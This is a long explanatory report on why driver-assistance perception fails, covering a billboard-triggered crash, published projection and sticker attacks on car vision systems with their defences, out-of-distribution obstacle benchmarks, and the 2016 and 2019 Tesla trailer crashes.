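The car in the crash almost certainly had no lidar, although several English-language reports presented the crash as a lidar failure. Carscoops expressed surprise that it happened in a car with lidar, and CarExpert wrote that the lidar had "detected two vans stopped on the road ahead". Li Auto identified the car as an L9 Pro and told 海峡都市报 that this version detects obstacles with cameras and radar. When the Pro went on sale in August 2023, TechNode's *Li Auto launches cheaper Pro version of L9 crossover* (2023) reported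 that it dropped the lidar of the more expensive Max version and had one 8-megapixel camera instead of six. Monika, in *Li Auto’s Li L9 Pro hits market, starting at 429,800 yuan*, also noted the missing roof lidar. The Autopian's *SUV With Emergency Braking Mistakes Billboard Ad For Real Car* attributes the crash to a car with lidar, but one of its captions mentions that cheaper L9s lack it.

The crash is therefore not evidence that lidar mistakes pictures for vehicles. There is a good case that lidar would have prevented the stop, because a billboard returns a flat sheet of points well above the road, but the crash does not prove it. The software would still have had to give the lidar data priority over the camera data. Li Auto later made lidar standard on its Pro driver-assistance package, as 环球网's *理想L系列智能焕新版发布* (2025) reported, and said the change brought the Pro's active safety up to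 the level of the Max.

The radar may have made things worse, because a bridge or a metal billboard can return an echo much like that of a stopped vehicle, and CarExpert says the L9 came to rest under a bridge. No account says whether the radar picked up such an echo.

A simpler check is to look at where an object touches the ground. The engineer in 海峡都市报 suggests that this could help software reject some false detections, because a vehicle on a billboard has its wheels too high. On a flat road, a real van's wheels appear below the horizon because the camera looks down at them. But if the camera is 1.4 metres above the road, the wheels of a van 100 metres ahead appear above the horizon when the road rises more than 1.4 metres over that distance, a gradient of 1.4 percent. Software that applied the rule without knowing the slope would discard real vans on gentle hills.

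### Projected signs and figures

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel produced such errors on purpose, using projectors and screens. They call the images phantoms, meaning depthless objects that a driver-assistance system mistakes for real ones. *MobilBye* (Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues, 2019) tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera and small display that owners add to a car. It warns the driver and shows speed limits but cannot brake. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) extended the work to a Tesla Model X with two generations of Tesla's onboard computer, HW 2.5 and HW 3.

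| System | Image | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobileye 630 PRO | Speed-limit sign on a screen | Car at about 25 km/h, 20 drives for every hour of the day | Recognised at all hours, most reliably in the evening and at night |
| Mobileye 630 PRO | Speed-limit sign projected from a drone | City street with a 30 km/h limit | Displayed a limit of 90 km/h |
| Tesla Model X | Stop sign that appeared briefly | Screen 2 metres in front of the car | Detected every time if visible for more than 0.416 seconds |
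| Tesla Model X, HW 2.5 | Pedestrian projected onto the road | Closed road, cruise control at 18 mph | Braked to 14 mph |
| Tesla Model X, HW 3 | Stop sign inside a video advertisement for half a second | Television screen on a closed campus road | Stopped in the road |

The Mobileye tests suggest that the system relied on a sign's outline but not its colour. It accepted speed-limit signs in every colour the team tried, even black and white, but rejected all seven altered outlines, including a triangle and a star. The team also projected 21 unusual speed limits. The system ignored 15 of them, read one correctly (5 km/h), and converted the other five to limits on its list, reading 88 as 80, for example, and 180 as 110. Nassi and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that the system does not ignore incorrect limits, since it ignored most of them. The conversions still clearly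 show a classifier assigning an unfamiliar image to the nearest label it has.

The duration matters for the Tesla because tracking over several frames is supposed to filter out brief errors. At 36 frames a second, 0.416 seconds is 15 frames, so even a rule that required 14 consecutive detections would not have excluded these signs. Sources disagree on the Tesla figure. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues say on their project page, also titled *Phantom of the ADAS*, that a stop sign lasting 0.125 seconds stopped the Tesla, but that is probably the figure for the Mobileye. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), which summarises an article in Wired, gives 0.42 seconds for Tesla and 0.125 for Mobileye.

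The perfect detection rate comes from a screen 2 metres away, where a sign is large and sharp, so it is weak evidence for a billboard at 50 metres. The two road tests are demonstrations, with no published success rate over many drives. The projected pedestrian made the car slow by only 4 mph, which is far from an emergency stop and presumably less braking than a real pedestrian would have required. The systems are also several years old. Still, they were commercial products, and the Tesla had a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors that should have detected nothing where the figure appeared.

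The researchers suspect that the car braked because of a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which it brakes for an object the camera detects even if no other sensor confirms it. They had no access to Tesla's software to check this. Such a policy would be reasonable because radar picks up a standing person poorly, so a car that waited for radar confirmation would hit some real pedestrians.

A driver can supervise the car's response to a projected pedestrian fairly well, because he sees the same image and knows that it is flat. He may miss a stop sign that appears on a billboard for half a second. If he does, the car brakes for no reason he can see, and he has to decide whether to override the brakes without knowing what the car has detected, unless he looks down at the display.

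### A committee of four small networks

The researchers argue that the fault lies in training. Detectors learn from images of real objects, without examples of pictures that people have labelled as fake, so training gives them no reason to tell the two apart. Their remedy, called GhostBusters, leaves the detector alone and checks its output. Once the detector has found a sign, the software cuts out that part of the image and passes it to four small neural networks:

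- The context network receives the surroundings with the sign itself blanked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface network looks for a texture that a sign would not have, such as bricks or leaves.
- The light network checks the brightness, since a projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one reflects.
- The depth network uses the movement of pixels between frames to judge the shape and position of the object.

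A fifth network uses the four networks' internal results, not just their verdicts, to decide whether the sign is real. The team trained the system on dashcam images of real signs at night and of signs projected onto nine surfaces. On 5,108 test images, it caught 99.4 percent of the projected signs without rejecting a real one. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6 percent. The system cut the rate at which projected signs fooled seven sign detectors from 81 to 99.7 percent, depending on the detector, to an average of less than 1 percent. It took 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics processor, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

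The four networks use different evidence, since at least one gave a different result from the others on 90 percent of the test images. That matters if someone designs a projection to defeat the check. In tests of eight known methods of misleading neural networks, the committee's accuracy was on average more than 50 percent better than any single member's.

No real signs were rejected in the test, but the true error rate could still be about 1 in 1,700, even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs. A heavily used car passes 1,700 signs within weeks, and rejecting a real stop sign means missing it. The test images also came from the same collection as the training images, so new streets and daylight could well produce more errors.

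The committee probably would not have helped Weedman either. A printed billboard reflects light normally and has a smooth surface, and a real stop sign is flat too, so only the context network could have done much to distinguish the two. The pictured vans should be easier to recognize as images, because real vans have depth, but the team built and tested the system for road signs.

Another approach is to add a machine-readable code to real signs, as Jalopnik and the 2019 Mobileye paper both suggest. In the paper's version, the code contains the sign's type and coordinates with a digital signature, so a copy on a billboard elsewhere would fail the check. The researchers concede that false GPS signals could defeat this check. Cars also could not reject uncoded signs during the long transition, because most real signs would still lack codes.

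### Altered signs on production cars

Other researchers have tried to make networks miss or misread a real sign by altering its surface, for instance with stickers. Security researchers call these adversarial attacks. Many papers report high success rates, usually on research models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025, tested published attacks on four production cars. Only 2 of the 30 combinations tested succeeded, a rate of 6.67 percent, compared with 51.6 percent in the original papers.

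The study's main explanation is that commercial systems keep a recognised sign in memory for a while, even if later frames do not show it. To hide a sign, an attack therefore has to work in nearly every frame as the car approaches. Suppose it hides the sign in 95 percent of frames, which would be an excellent result in a test on single images. Over 60 frames, if each were independent, the chance of hiding it in all of them would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent. Real frames are not independent, so the true chance would be higher, but the memory clearly makes the attack harder.

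A second reason is probably that researchers tune an attack to a network they can inspect, while a carmaker's network is different and secret. An alteration that exploits one network's weights often has no effect on another. Pictures and projections do not depend on those weights, because almost any network trained to detect stop signs can mistake a good image of one for a real sign.

The result is less reassuring for billboards because the study tested only attacks that hide signs. Memory makes those attacks harder but makes it easier to fool the system with a false sign. If a false sign has a 5 percent chance of being recognised in each of 60 independent frames, the system has about a 95 percent chance of recognising it at least once, and then retains it. A maker can require several detections before the system stores a sign, but the Tesla results suggest that half a second of a clear picture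 was enough in 2020.

The test conditions also helped the cars, because the researchers drove at 5 mph in daylight. At that speed, a camera running at 36 frames a second captures about 480 frames over the last 30 metres. This gives the system ten times as many chances to identify the altered object correctly as it would have at 50 mph. The study is good evidence that an attack's success against a research model does not carry over to a car on sale, but it is still unclear how often the same attacks would work at normal road speeds.

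### The wall painted as a road

A picture can also hide an obstacle. In March 2025 Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, published the video *Can You Fool A Self-Driving Car?*, in which a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot drives through a foam wall painted to look like the road beyond it. A car with lidar stopped in front of the same wall. If the Tesla's software labelled the painted asphalt as road, it made the opposite of the billboard error and missed a real object.

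Viewers' strongest objection was that Rober had used Autopilot and not the more capable Full Self-Driving. Kyle Paul, another YouTuber, later repeated the test with Full Self-Driving. An older Model Y did not stop for his wall and he had to brake, but a Cybertruck with newer hardware and software did stop. Viewers also objected that the footage appeared to show Autopilot switching off just before the impact. This matters less, because a car that had detected the wall in time would already have been braking. Some also complained that the lidar car came from Luminar, which sells lidar. That is a reason to want independent tests, though it does not change what the Tesla did.

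The two videos suggest that the result depends heavily on the software version, and that a camera-only car can sometimes detect a flat picture. With only a few runs each, they cannot establish how well either system detects walls, and few people will ever encounter a painted wall.

### The cost of braking for nothing

If a car cannot be sure whether a van is real, it may seem safest to brake. For a single decision, the rule is to brake when

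p × (cost of hitting a real object) > (1 − p) × (cost of braking for nothing)

where p is the probability that the object is real. Suppose hitting a stopped van is 50 times as costly as braking for nothing. The car should then brake whenever p is above 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. But of all the objects with a probability just at that threshold, 50 in 51 are not there. A policy that is sensible each time produces a great many false alarms, and the Li Auto crash shows that one of them can injure people.

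The number of decisions makes this worse. A camera that delivers 36 frames a second delivers a million in about 7.7 hours. If the software raised a false alarm in one frame per million and braked each time, the car would stop unnecessarily about that often, or every 540 miles at 70 mph. If the driver needed emergency braking once in 1,000 hours, there would be about 130 false stops for each useful one. He would soon learn to press the accelerator whenever the car braked, even when the braking was necessary.

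Requiring a detection in several consecutive frames solves this for random errors, since two independent one-in-a-million errors almost never occur in a row. It does not help with a billboard. Waiting also takes time, and at 70 mph the car travels about 16 metres every half second. A compromise is to brake gently at first and harder if the evidence gets stronger. The Tesla that slowed by 4 mph for a projected pedestrian may have been doing this, or it may have stopped detecting the figure.

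Switching off emergency braking would avoid its false alarms but give up a large safety benefit. CarExpert cites a 2022 study for the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which forward-collision warning combined with emergency braking reduced crash risk by 49 percent and injury risk by 53 percent. A maker therefore has to tolerate some false braking, and how much depends on the road, the following traffic and what drivers will accept.

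In February 2022, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE22002), the first stage of a defect investigation, after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about unexpected braking in Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Owners reported that the cars braked suddenly at highway speeds while driver-assistance features such as adaptive cruise control were in use, often several times in one drive. NHTSA estimated that the inquiry covered 416,000 cars, and by May 2022 it had received 758 complaints, or about one for every 550 cars.

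The complaints came after Tesla switched to cameras alone, so the loss of radar is a plausible cause, but the timing does not prove it. The complaints also cannot be used to work out how often false braking happens, because most owners never write to a regulator. If 416,000 cars were each driven for an hour a day, with one false stop every 7.7 hours, there would be 54,000 false stops a day. According to the OECD's summary, NHTSA has since closed the inquiry, which by then covered nearly 695,000 cars.

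## Tests with objects the model never learned

The moon and the billboard misled cars because they resembled something the network had learned, but an armchair that has fallen off a trailer may resemble nothing on the network's list of labels. A driver would steer round it, but a perception system may fail to report it, and then the car drives on. Carmakers rarely publish how their networks handle such objects, so most public evidence comes from research benchmarks, which let many teams test their models on the same images or lidar scans.

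### An armchair labelled as road

*Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a lidar scan of an armchair on a road. An ordinary segmentation model, which had no label for armchairs, labelled the armchair "road".

Camera models for driving research commonly learn from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs with 19 labels such as road, car, pole and vegetation. Such a model may give a fallen branch several of these labels, marking the leaves as vegetation, the bare wood as a pole, and the thin parts as road. The planning software might still steer around the parts marked vegetation, but it would treat the parts marked road as safe to drive on.

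Object detectors have a different weakness, which Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*. Training treats every unlabelled object as background, so a detector learns to ignore it. The detector then draws no box around the armchair and gives no sign that it missed anything. A segmentation model at least scores every pixel, and other software can check those scores.

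### Scores that flag unknown objects

The simplest check uses the softmax shares. If even the largest share is low, no label clearly fits. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, start from this score:

unknown score = 1 − largest softmax share

A pixel with shares of 0.40 for road, 0.35 for vegetation and 0.25 for pole gets 0.60, while a pixel with 0.98 for road gets 0.02. But the moon example's raw scores of 4, 1 and 1 get the same 0.09 as raw scores of −6, −9 and −9, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores.

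The energy score keeps that information:

energy = −log(sum of e^(raw score) over all labels)

With the natural logarithm, the first case has an energy of −4.1 and the second 5.9. A threshold of 0 would flag only the second. This works as long as unknown objects get low raw scores, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

Both scores also flag normal things. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that uncertainty remains at long range, in rare classes and near the borders between classes, such as road and pavement. A system can therefore flag a distant cyclist as unknown, as it would an armchair. According to *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), simple confidence and distance scores do poorly on a leading camera benchmark. On a measure that combines missed objects and false alarms, they get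 less than 15 out of 100 on one part and less than 12 on another.

### Training on artificial outliers

Many teams now train the network on examples of unknown objects to try to make it flag others that were not in its training data. Real examples are scarce, so the teams make their own. Li and colleagues pick a random patch of road in a lidar scan, generate a smooth random pattern over it, and raise the points where the pattern is highest. They keep the largest connected bump and label it unknown. Because the bump has no particular shape, the network cannot just memorise a few kinds of object.

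The choice of training examples made a large difference in their comparison. They first trained a model on objects that the data set's annotators had left unlabelled, such as bins, parking meters and lamps. It scored 2.09 out of 100 on average precision, a measure explained below. A version trained on the artificial bumps scored 67.10. Their full method, which scored 74.24, also uses the unlabelled objects, but with a weaker training signal, and adjusts each score to account for the network's lower confidence on rare classes.

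Mu and colleagues object that artificial outliers often train networks to rely on the wrong cue. If researchers paste a sofa from another photo collection into a street scene, a network can detect it by its foreign texture. The network may then miss a traffic cone or bin in the driving lane, because cones and bins look familiar. The team therefore cut objects out of Cityscapes scenes and placed them on the road, producing over 6,000 images in which only the object's position is wrong. This seems a sensible correction, since much of what falls onto roads is ordinary. However, the researchers say that relying on layout makes their model less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles.

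### Detecting an obstacle without naming it

A car can avoid an armchair without identifying it as one. Ilyas and colleagues added one label, "unknown", to an ordinary object detector. They asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street, then used an image generator to paint them onto empty road or in place of cars and other known objects. A second detector checked that each object had appeared. The main training set contained 15,604 painted objects in 10,702 images.

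In a test with 557 real obstacles on the road, the new detector found 474, or 85 percent. An ordinary detector trained on the same photographs found only 142, even though the team counted any box on an obstacle as a success, regardless of its label. But the new detector also reported 471 objects that were not there, so about half of its reports were false. On a more varied set of images from the web, it found 57 percent of the objects, with 1,222 false reports. Its accuracy on known objects fell slightly, from 42.2 to 40.6 on the usual 100-point measure.

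Other methods first detect everything that might be an object and then filter out the known and harmless ones. Mu and colleagues criticise these methods for running several large networks in sequence, which takes too long in a moving car. Another approach, occupancy prediction, divides the space around the car into small blocks and estimates which are filled. In principle, it can register an armchair as filled space even if it has no suitable label for the armchair.

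### How the benchmarks keep score

The two most common measures in this research both start by ranking all pixels or points from most to least suspicious. Suppose three of ten points belong to an unknown object, and they rank first, third and sixth.

For each unknown point, precision is the share of the list, up to and including that point, that is really unknown. Average precision is the mean of these shares. Here the shares are 1 of 1, 2 of 3 and 3 of 6, so the average precision is (1 + 0.67 + 0.5) ÷ 3, or 72 percent. A perfect ranking scores 100 percent.

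The false-positive rate at 95 percent recall is the share of normal points the software wrongly flags when it flags enough points to catch 95 percent of the unknown ones. A lower rate is better. With only three unknown points, the software must catch all three, so it has to flag the first six points. Three of the seven normal points are among those six, which gives a rate of 43 percent.

Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms, because unknown objects are so rare. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *ReinSeg*, tested their model on 1,960 lidar scans with 193.9 million points. Only 87,499 of these, about 1 in 2,200, belonged to unknown objects. At a false-positive rate of 10.61 percent, the model flagged 20.55 million normal points to catch about 83,000 unknown ones, or nearly 250 false alarms for each correct detection. A car would have to use a stricter threshold and accept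 that it would miss more unknown objects.

### Results on camera images

SegmentMeIfYouCan is a camera benchmark with two tracks. According to *SAFe* (2026), the anomaly track tests methods on larger objects anywhere in the scene, and the obstacle track tests them on small objects on the road. Another benchmark, Fishyscapes, includes Lost and Found, which has real small objects on the road. The results below come from Mu and colleagues, whose own method is LARAD. The rows up to 2024 show how the field has developed.

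| Method | Anomaly track: average precision | Anomaly track: false-positive rate | Obstacle track: average precision | Obstacle track: false-positive rate | Lost and Found: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL (2022) | 49.10 | 40.80 | 5.00 | 12.70 | – |
| RbA (2023) | 90.90 | 11.60 | 91.80 | 0.50 | 70.81 |
| UNO (2024) | 96.33 | 1.98 | 93.20 | 0.20 | 74.80 |
| UEM (2025) | 95.58 | 4.70 | 94.38 | 0.10 | – |
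| OoDDINO (2025) | 85.60 | 7.70 | 94.50 | 0.05 | – |
| PixOOD (2026) | 68.88 | 54.33 | 88.90 | 0.30 | 93.55 |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.59 | 2.51 | 90.61 | 0.07 | 77.81 |

Methods have improved greatly since 2022, and the best scores on the anomaly track leave little room for further progress. But a method that does well on one benchmark may do poorly on another. PixOOD is far ahead on Lost and Found, yet on the anomaly track it wrongly flags more than half of the normal pixels when set to catch 95 percent of the unknown ones.

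Record claims also depend on which methods are compared. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its score of 75.01 on Lost and Found is the highest among the methods it compares, but PixOOD scores 93.55. The result is still notable because the method needs no extra training.

*Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) points out that both benchmarks score only the road region, so they don't count false alarms elsewhere in the image. A car that processed the whole image would have to deal with those too. Even within the road region, a false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent means 500 false pixels for every million. Software can filter out scattered pixels, but 500 in one clump are enough to look like an obstacle.

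### Results on lidar scans

Spotting the Unexpected (STU) is the main lidar benchmark. Its scans include objects that the organisers placed on the road, such as buckets, chairs and surfboards, and others that were there by chance. Researchers can check their models on a validation set with known answers, but the answers for the test set are hidden.

| Method | Average precision, validation set | Average precision, hidden test set |
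|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble (older baseline) | 6.94 | 5.17 |
| LIDO (2026) | 27.54 | – |
| ReinSeg (2026) | 35.67 | – |
| Li and colleagues (2026) | 74.24 | 61.31 |
| SRR (2026) | 85.13 | – |
| COVAL | 89.00 | – |

The last two figures come from Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection*. Their SRR method learns to reconstruct the features of normal scenes and flags whatever it reconstructs unusually. They combine it with a segmentation model and claim the best result so far on the validation set. That may well be right, but the hidden test is a better guide. The model of Li and colleagues scored 13 points lower on the hidden test than on the validation set, and the newer methods may also score lower there.

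The results are less encouraging when whole objects are counted. On the hidden test, Li and colleagues' method outlined about 26 percent of the unknown objects closely enough to count. Their published scores imply that roughly 40 percent of the objects it reported were real. An older method found slightly more, also about 26 percent, but only about 1 in 90 of its reports was real, so the newer method's improvement is mostly in fewer false alarms. Some of the three quarters of objects that went unmatched were probably partly detected, and a car might brake for an armchair even if the software outlines only half of it.

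Zhang and colleagues also show that combining sensors can help or hurt, depending on how it is done. Adding images from eight cameras raised their lidar model's average precision from 30.02 to 35.67, but only because they limited how far the images could alter the lidar features. Without that limit, adding the images lowered the score to 18.43.

### Fail2Drive

A good score for flagging points does not show that the car would stop. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested whole driving models, which turn sensor data into driving decisions, and scored only how they drove. The tests ran in CARLA, the simulator Kimbrell and colleagues also used.

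The benchmark has 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic. One is a standard CARLA scene of the kind the models trained on, and the other makes a single change, of one of 17 types, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal. Because nothing else differs, a fall in the score is fairly good evidence that the change caused it.

| Model | Input | Success on familiar routes | Success on altered routes | Relative fall |
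|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |

On average, the success rate fell by 22.8 percent. A program with hand-written rules and access to the simulator's own data completed 95.3 percent of the altered routes and 97.0 percent of the familiar ones, so the altered routes were not unreasonably hard.

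How far performance fell depended on what the car had to do. The team looked more closely at the four strongest models, using a score from 0 to 100 that combines success with driving quality. The score fell by 7.2 percent when the models only had to slow down or stop for something unfamiliar. It fell by 33.6 percent when they had to steer round an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 53.6 percent when they needed a new kind of behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road.

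The animals belong to the mildest group. HiP-AD was more likely to label an animal a pedestrian when its legs looked human, and it drew the detection box around the legs. Animals built somewhat like people, such as deer and zebras, were more likely to trigger the right response in HiP-AD and TransFuser++. This look-alike error helps, because a car that labels a zebra "pedestrian" will brake for it. But the car brakes by luck, without having recognized the animal, and the models often misclassified or ignored low animals such as pigs and crocodiles.

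PlanT 2.0 provides the clearest example of shortcut learning. It scored 100 at a construction site with cones beside it, but 0 when the team removed the cones and left the large warning sign standing. Poor vision cannot explain the failure, because PlanT 2.0 receives the true position of every object from the CARLA simulator instead of camera images. It had apparently learned to change lanes for cones rather than for a blocked lane. It also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that did not block its path, probably because CARLA places cones in similar positions.

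Lidar did not solve the problem either. TransFuser++ hit unfamiliar obstacles that were clearly visible in its lidar data but had no bounding boxes drawn around them. On one blocked road, it correctly detected a vehicle but still planned to drive on at full speed. When a wall blocked the road, usually one printed with a picture of a road, the scores of all four models fell from around 100 to 0. The car with lidar in Mark Rober's video did stop at such a wall, so lidar data can be enough if the software acts on it.

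Some of these numbers overstate the underlying error. The familiar route paired with the wall route has no obstacle, so the models fell to 0 partly because they had never learned to stop and wait. When stickers and snow covered stop signs, SimLingo's violations rose from 6 to 33 percent of cases because it stopped too far from the line, not because it missed the signs. The 100 pairs cover 17 types of change, so each type has only about six pairs. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation.

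### Predicting when a detector has missed someone

A second program might flag images in which a detector has probably missed something. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) built such a monitor for missed people. It compares the internal features of YOLOv8, a common detector, with a description of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose image network. It condenses each into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. The team trained it on images for which they knew whether the detector had missed anyone. A small angle means the detector probably found everybody, and a large one raises an alarm.

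The team set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. In the everyday photographs that the monitor accepted, the detector had found 84.5 percent of the people, compared with 64.3 percent across all photographs. In the photographs that three methods for flagging unfamiliar images accepted, it had found only about 65 percent. This result matters for the scores described above because it suggests that a detector often misses people in ordinary images, where nothing looks unfamiliar.

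The monitor is much weaker on new kinds of image. Across six sets, including cartoons, sketches and tattoos, the detector found 34.2 percent of people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 29.1 percent without it. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85 percent for both familiar and new kinds of image, which is inconsistent with its table. On the bad-weather set, the most relevant to driving, the detection rate rose from 66.1 to 71.4 percent.

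The monitor only rejects images and does not find the missing people, so a car would need a safe response to each rejection, such as slowing down or alerting the driver. At 36 frames a second, a 5 percent false-alarm rate could mean almost two false alarms every second. The team did not test the monitor on driving footage, and running two large networks takes time that a moving car may not have.

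### What this says about cars on sale

Whether an object is unknown depends on the training data. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025), a paper from the Technical University of Munich and BMW, defines a case as unusual if its probability under the training data is close to zero. Once engineers add enough examples of a case, it is no longer unusual. The paper mentions an earlier classification that listed traffic jams as an anomaly, although the Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams.

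The standard Cityscapes training set has 2,975 images, while a carmaker with a million cars on the road can record a far larger number of odd objects. An armchair that is unknown to a Cityscapes model may therefore be familiar to the carmaker's network. But a car's computer has to run every function at once on limited power, and Zhang and colleagues needed a powerful desktop graphics card to process about 22 scans a second. The benchmarks do not show which of these differences matters more, so their error rates do not apply to any car on sale.

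The mechanisms probably carry over to other systems. Any network with a fixed list of labels will encounter objects that are not on the list, and a driving model trained on examples can learn to respond to cones instead of obstacles. An end-to-end network is at least as vulnerable to this as a modular one.

Outsiders could test production cars by placing objects on a closed track. But if the list of objects is public, the maker can train on it, and the objects are no longer unknown. The testers would have to keep the objects secret and change them regularly, much as STU withholds the answers to its test set. Without such tests, a driver cannot know which objects his car has learned, and a car that has steered round ten cardboard boxes may still not react to a ladder.

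## White trailers in Florida, 2016 and 2019

Even an ordinary object can be missing from a network's training data. In May 2016, and again in March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot drove at about 70 mph into the side of a trailer that a truck was pulling across a Florida highway. Each car went under the trailer, which sheared off the roof and killed the driver. Neither the cars nor the drivers braked.

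### Williston, May 2016

Joshua Brown was driving his Model S east on US Highway 27A near Williston on a clear afternoon. The highway is divided, but traffic can enter from side roads and cross it. An oncoming truck turned left across his lanes, and the car hit its trailer at 74 mph, 9 mph above the limit, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The police later cited the truck driver for failing to give way.

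Brown had time to react. The two drivers could see each other from 345 metres, or for up to 10.4 seconds at the car's speed. According to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), he should have been able to see the truck for at least seven seconds. By the formula Vassilev and colleagues use, a car braking hard on a dry road, at about 7 metres per second squared, needs about 109 metres to stop from 74 mph, including one second of reaction time. Brown would have had to respond about 3.3 seconds before the impact. Gentle braking, at 3 metres per second squared, would have taken about 215 metres, so he would have had to respond about 6.5 seconds before the impact. A witness behind the truck saw the car come over a rise and thought it would need to slow down.

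Brown's last action was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds during that time. The NTSB found no sign of alcohol, drugs or fatigue, and could not determine why he was not watching the road.

### Why neither sensor reported the trailer

Tesla and its supplier gave different explanations. In a blog post of 30 June 2016, which WRAL TechWire reprinted, Tesla wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky". Mobileye, the Israeli company whose chip processed the camera images, said that emergency braking of that generation was meant to prevent rear-end collisions and did not respond to crossing vehicles. In the same statement, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on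 Autopilot’s automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye’s system*, Mobileye said it planned to add some ability to respond to crossing vehicles in 2018.

Tesla's explanation is physically plausible. A network finds an outline from differences between neighbouring pixels. In a common image format, brightness runs from 0 to 255, and the camera records anything brighter as 255. If the trailer and the sky both reach that limit, the edge between them disappears, and no network can recover it. The sun was high and behind the car, so it probably lit the side of the trailer that faced the camera. But nobody outside Tesla could check whether this happened, because the images investigators recovered from the car came from an earlier, unrelated event.

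The space under a trailer makes the problem worse. The lower edge of the trailer in the 2019 crash was about 1.1 metres above the road. On a level road, a camera 1.4 metres up and 50 metres from such a trailer can see under it to the road surface up to 233 metres ahead. If the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, the trailer's lower edge appears only 6 pixels below the horizon. Software that checks the asphalt for obstacles could therefore find a clear lane between the truck's wheels. This matters because Tesla said that, since January 2016, Autopilot had braked for any "interruption of the ground plane" that the radar confirmed.

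Mobileye's explanation applies in any light. NHTSA found that its chip recognised vehicles using a large collection of images of their rear ends, in which the side of a trailer was not a "true" target. Although trucks are common on motorways, the system therefore had little basis for recognising one from the side.

The radar judges height poorly, and it also relies on closing speed to tell moving traffic from stationary objects. A truck crossing at a right angle moves neither towards the car nor away from it, so a car travelling at 74 mph measures a closing speed of 74 mph, as it would for a bridge or an overhead sign. Tesla said the trailer's radar signature "would have looked very similar to an overhead sign". The wording suggests that this was an inference, and the NTSB found no record that the car had identified the truck.

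Emergency braking also required the camera and the radar to agree, so a miss by either sensor prevented it. If each sensor detected 90 percent of trailers and their errors were independent, both would detect only 81 percent.

The NTSB found that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck", but did not settle how much the white paint contributed. None of the dozen carmakers that NHTSA surveyed had designed their emergency braking to handle crossing vehicles in models up to 2016, and a Mercedes failed the same crossing tests as a Tesla. NHTSA found no defect and closed its investigation in January 2017. It judged whether the system worked as its makers intended, but did not decide whether they should have let drivers use it on a road with crossing traffic.

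Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, told Reuters that his company had broken with Tesla because Tesla was "pushing the envelope in terms of safety", as Fortune (2016) reported. He said Autopilot was not designed to cover all possible crash situations safely. He was speaking about a former customer, but his company knew the camera system's limits well.

In its blog post, Tesla also defended Autopilot's record, saying this was the system's first known death in just over 130 million miles, compared with one every 94 million miles for all vehicles in the US. But a rate can't be estimated precisely from a single death. The 95% confidence interval runs from one death per 23 million miles to one per 5 billion. Tesla was also comparing relatively new cars, driven mostly on highways, with all vehicles on all roads.

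### Braking on radar alone

Tesla's technical response came in September 2016 with version 8 of its software. Electrek's *Tesla releases the details of its new radar processing technology* reproduces the company's explanation. The radar, which had only supplemented the camera, was to become a primary sensor that could trigger braking even if the camera detected nothing.

The difficulty was false alarms. A discarded drinks can with its hollow base towards the car can return as strong an echo as a large obstacle. An overhead sign beyond a rise in the road can appear to be in the car's path, and by the time the road levels out it is too late to brake. Neither the navigation data nor the GPS height reading was accurate enough to rule this out.

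Tesla's solution was to collect the positions of harmless objects from its customers' cars. When several cars had driven safely past a stationary radar object, the company would add its location to a list of objects to ignore. For an object not on the list, the car would brake gently at first, and at full strength only when it calculated that a collision was about 99.99 percent certain.

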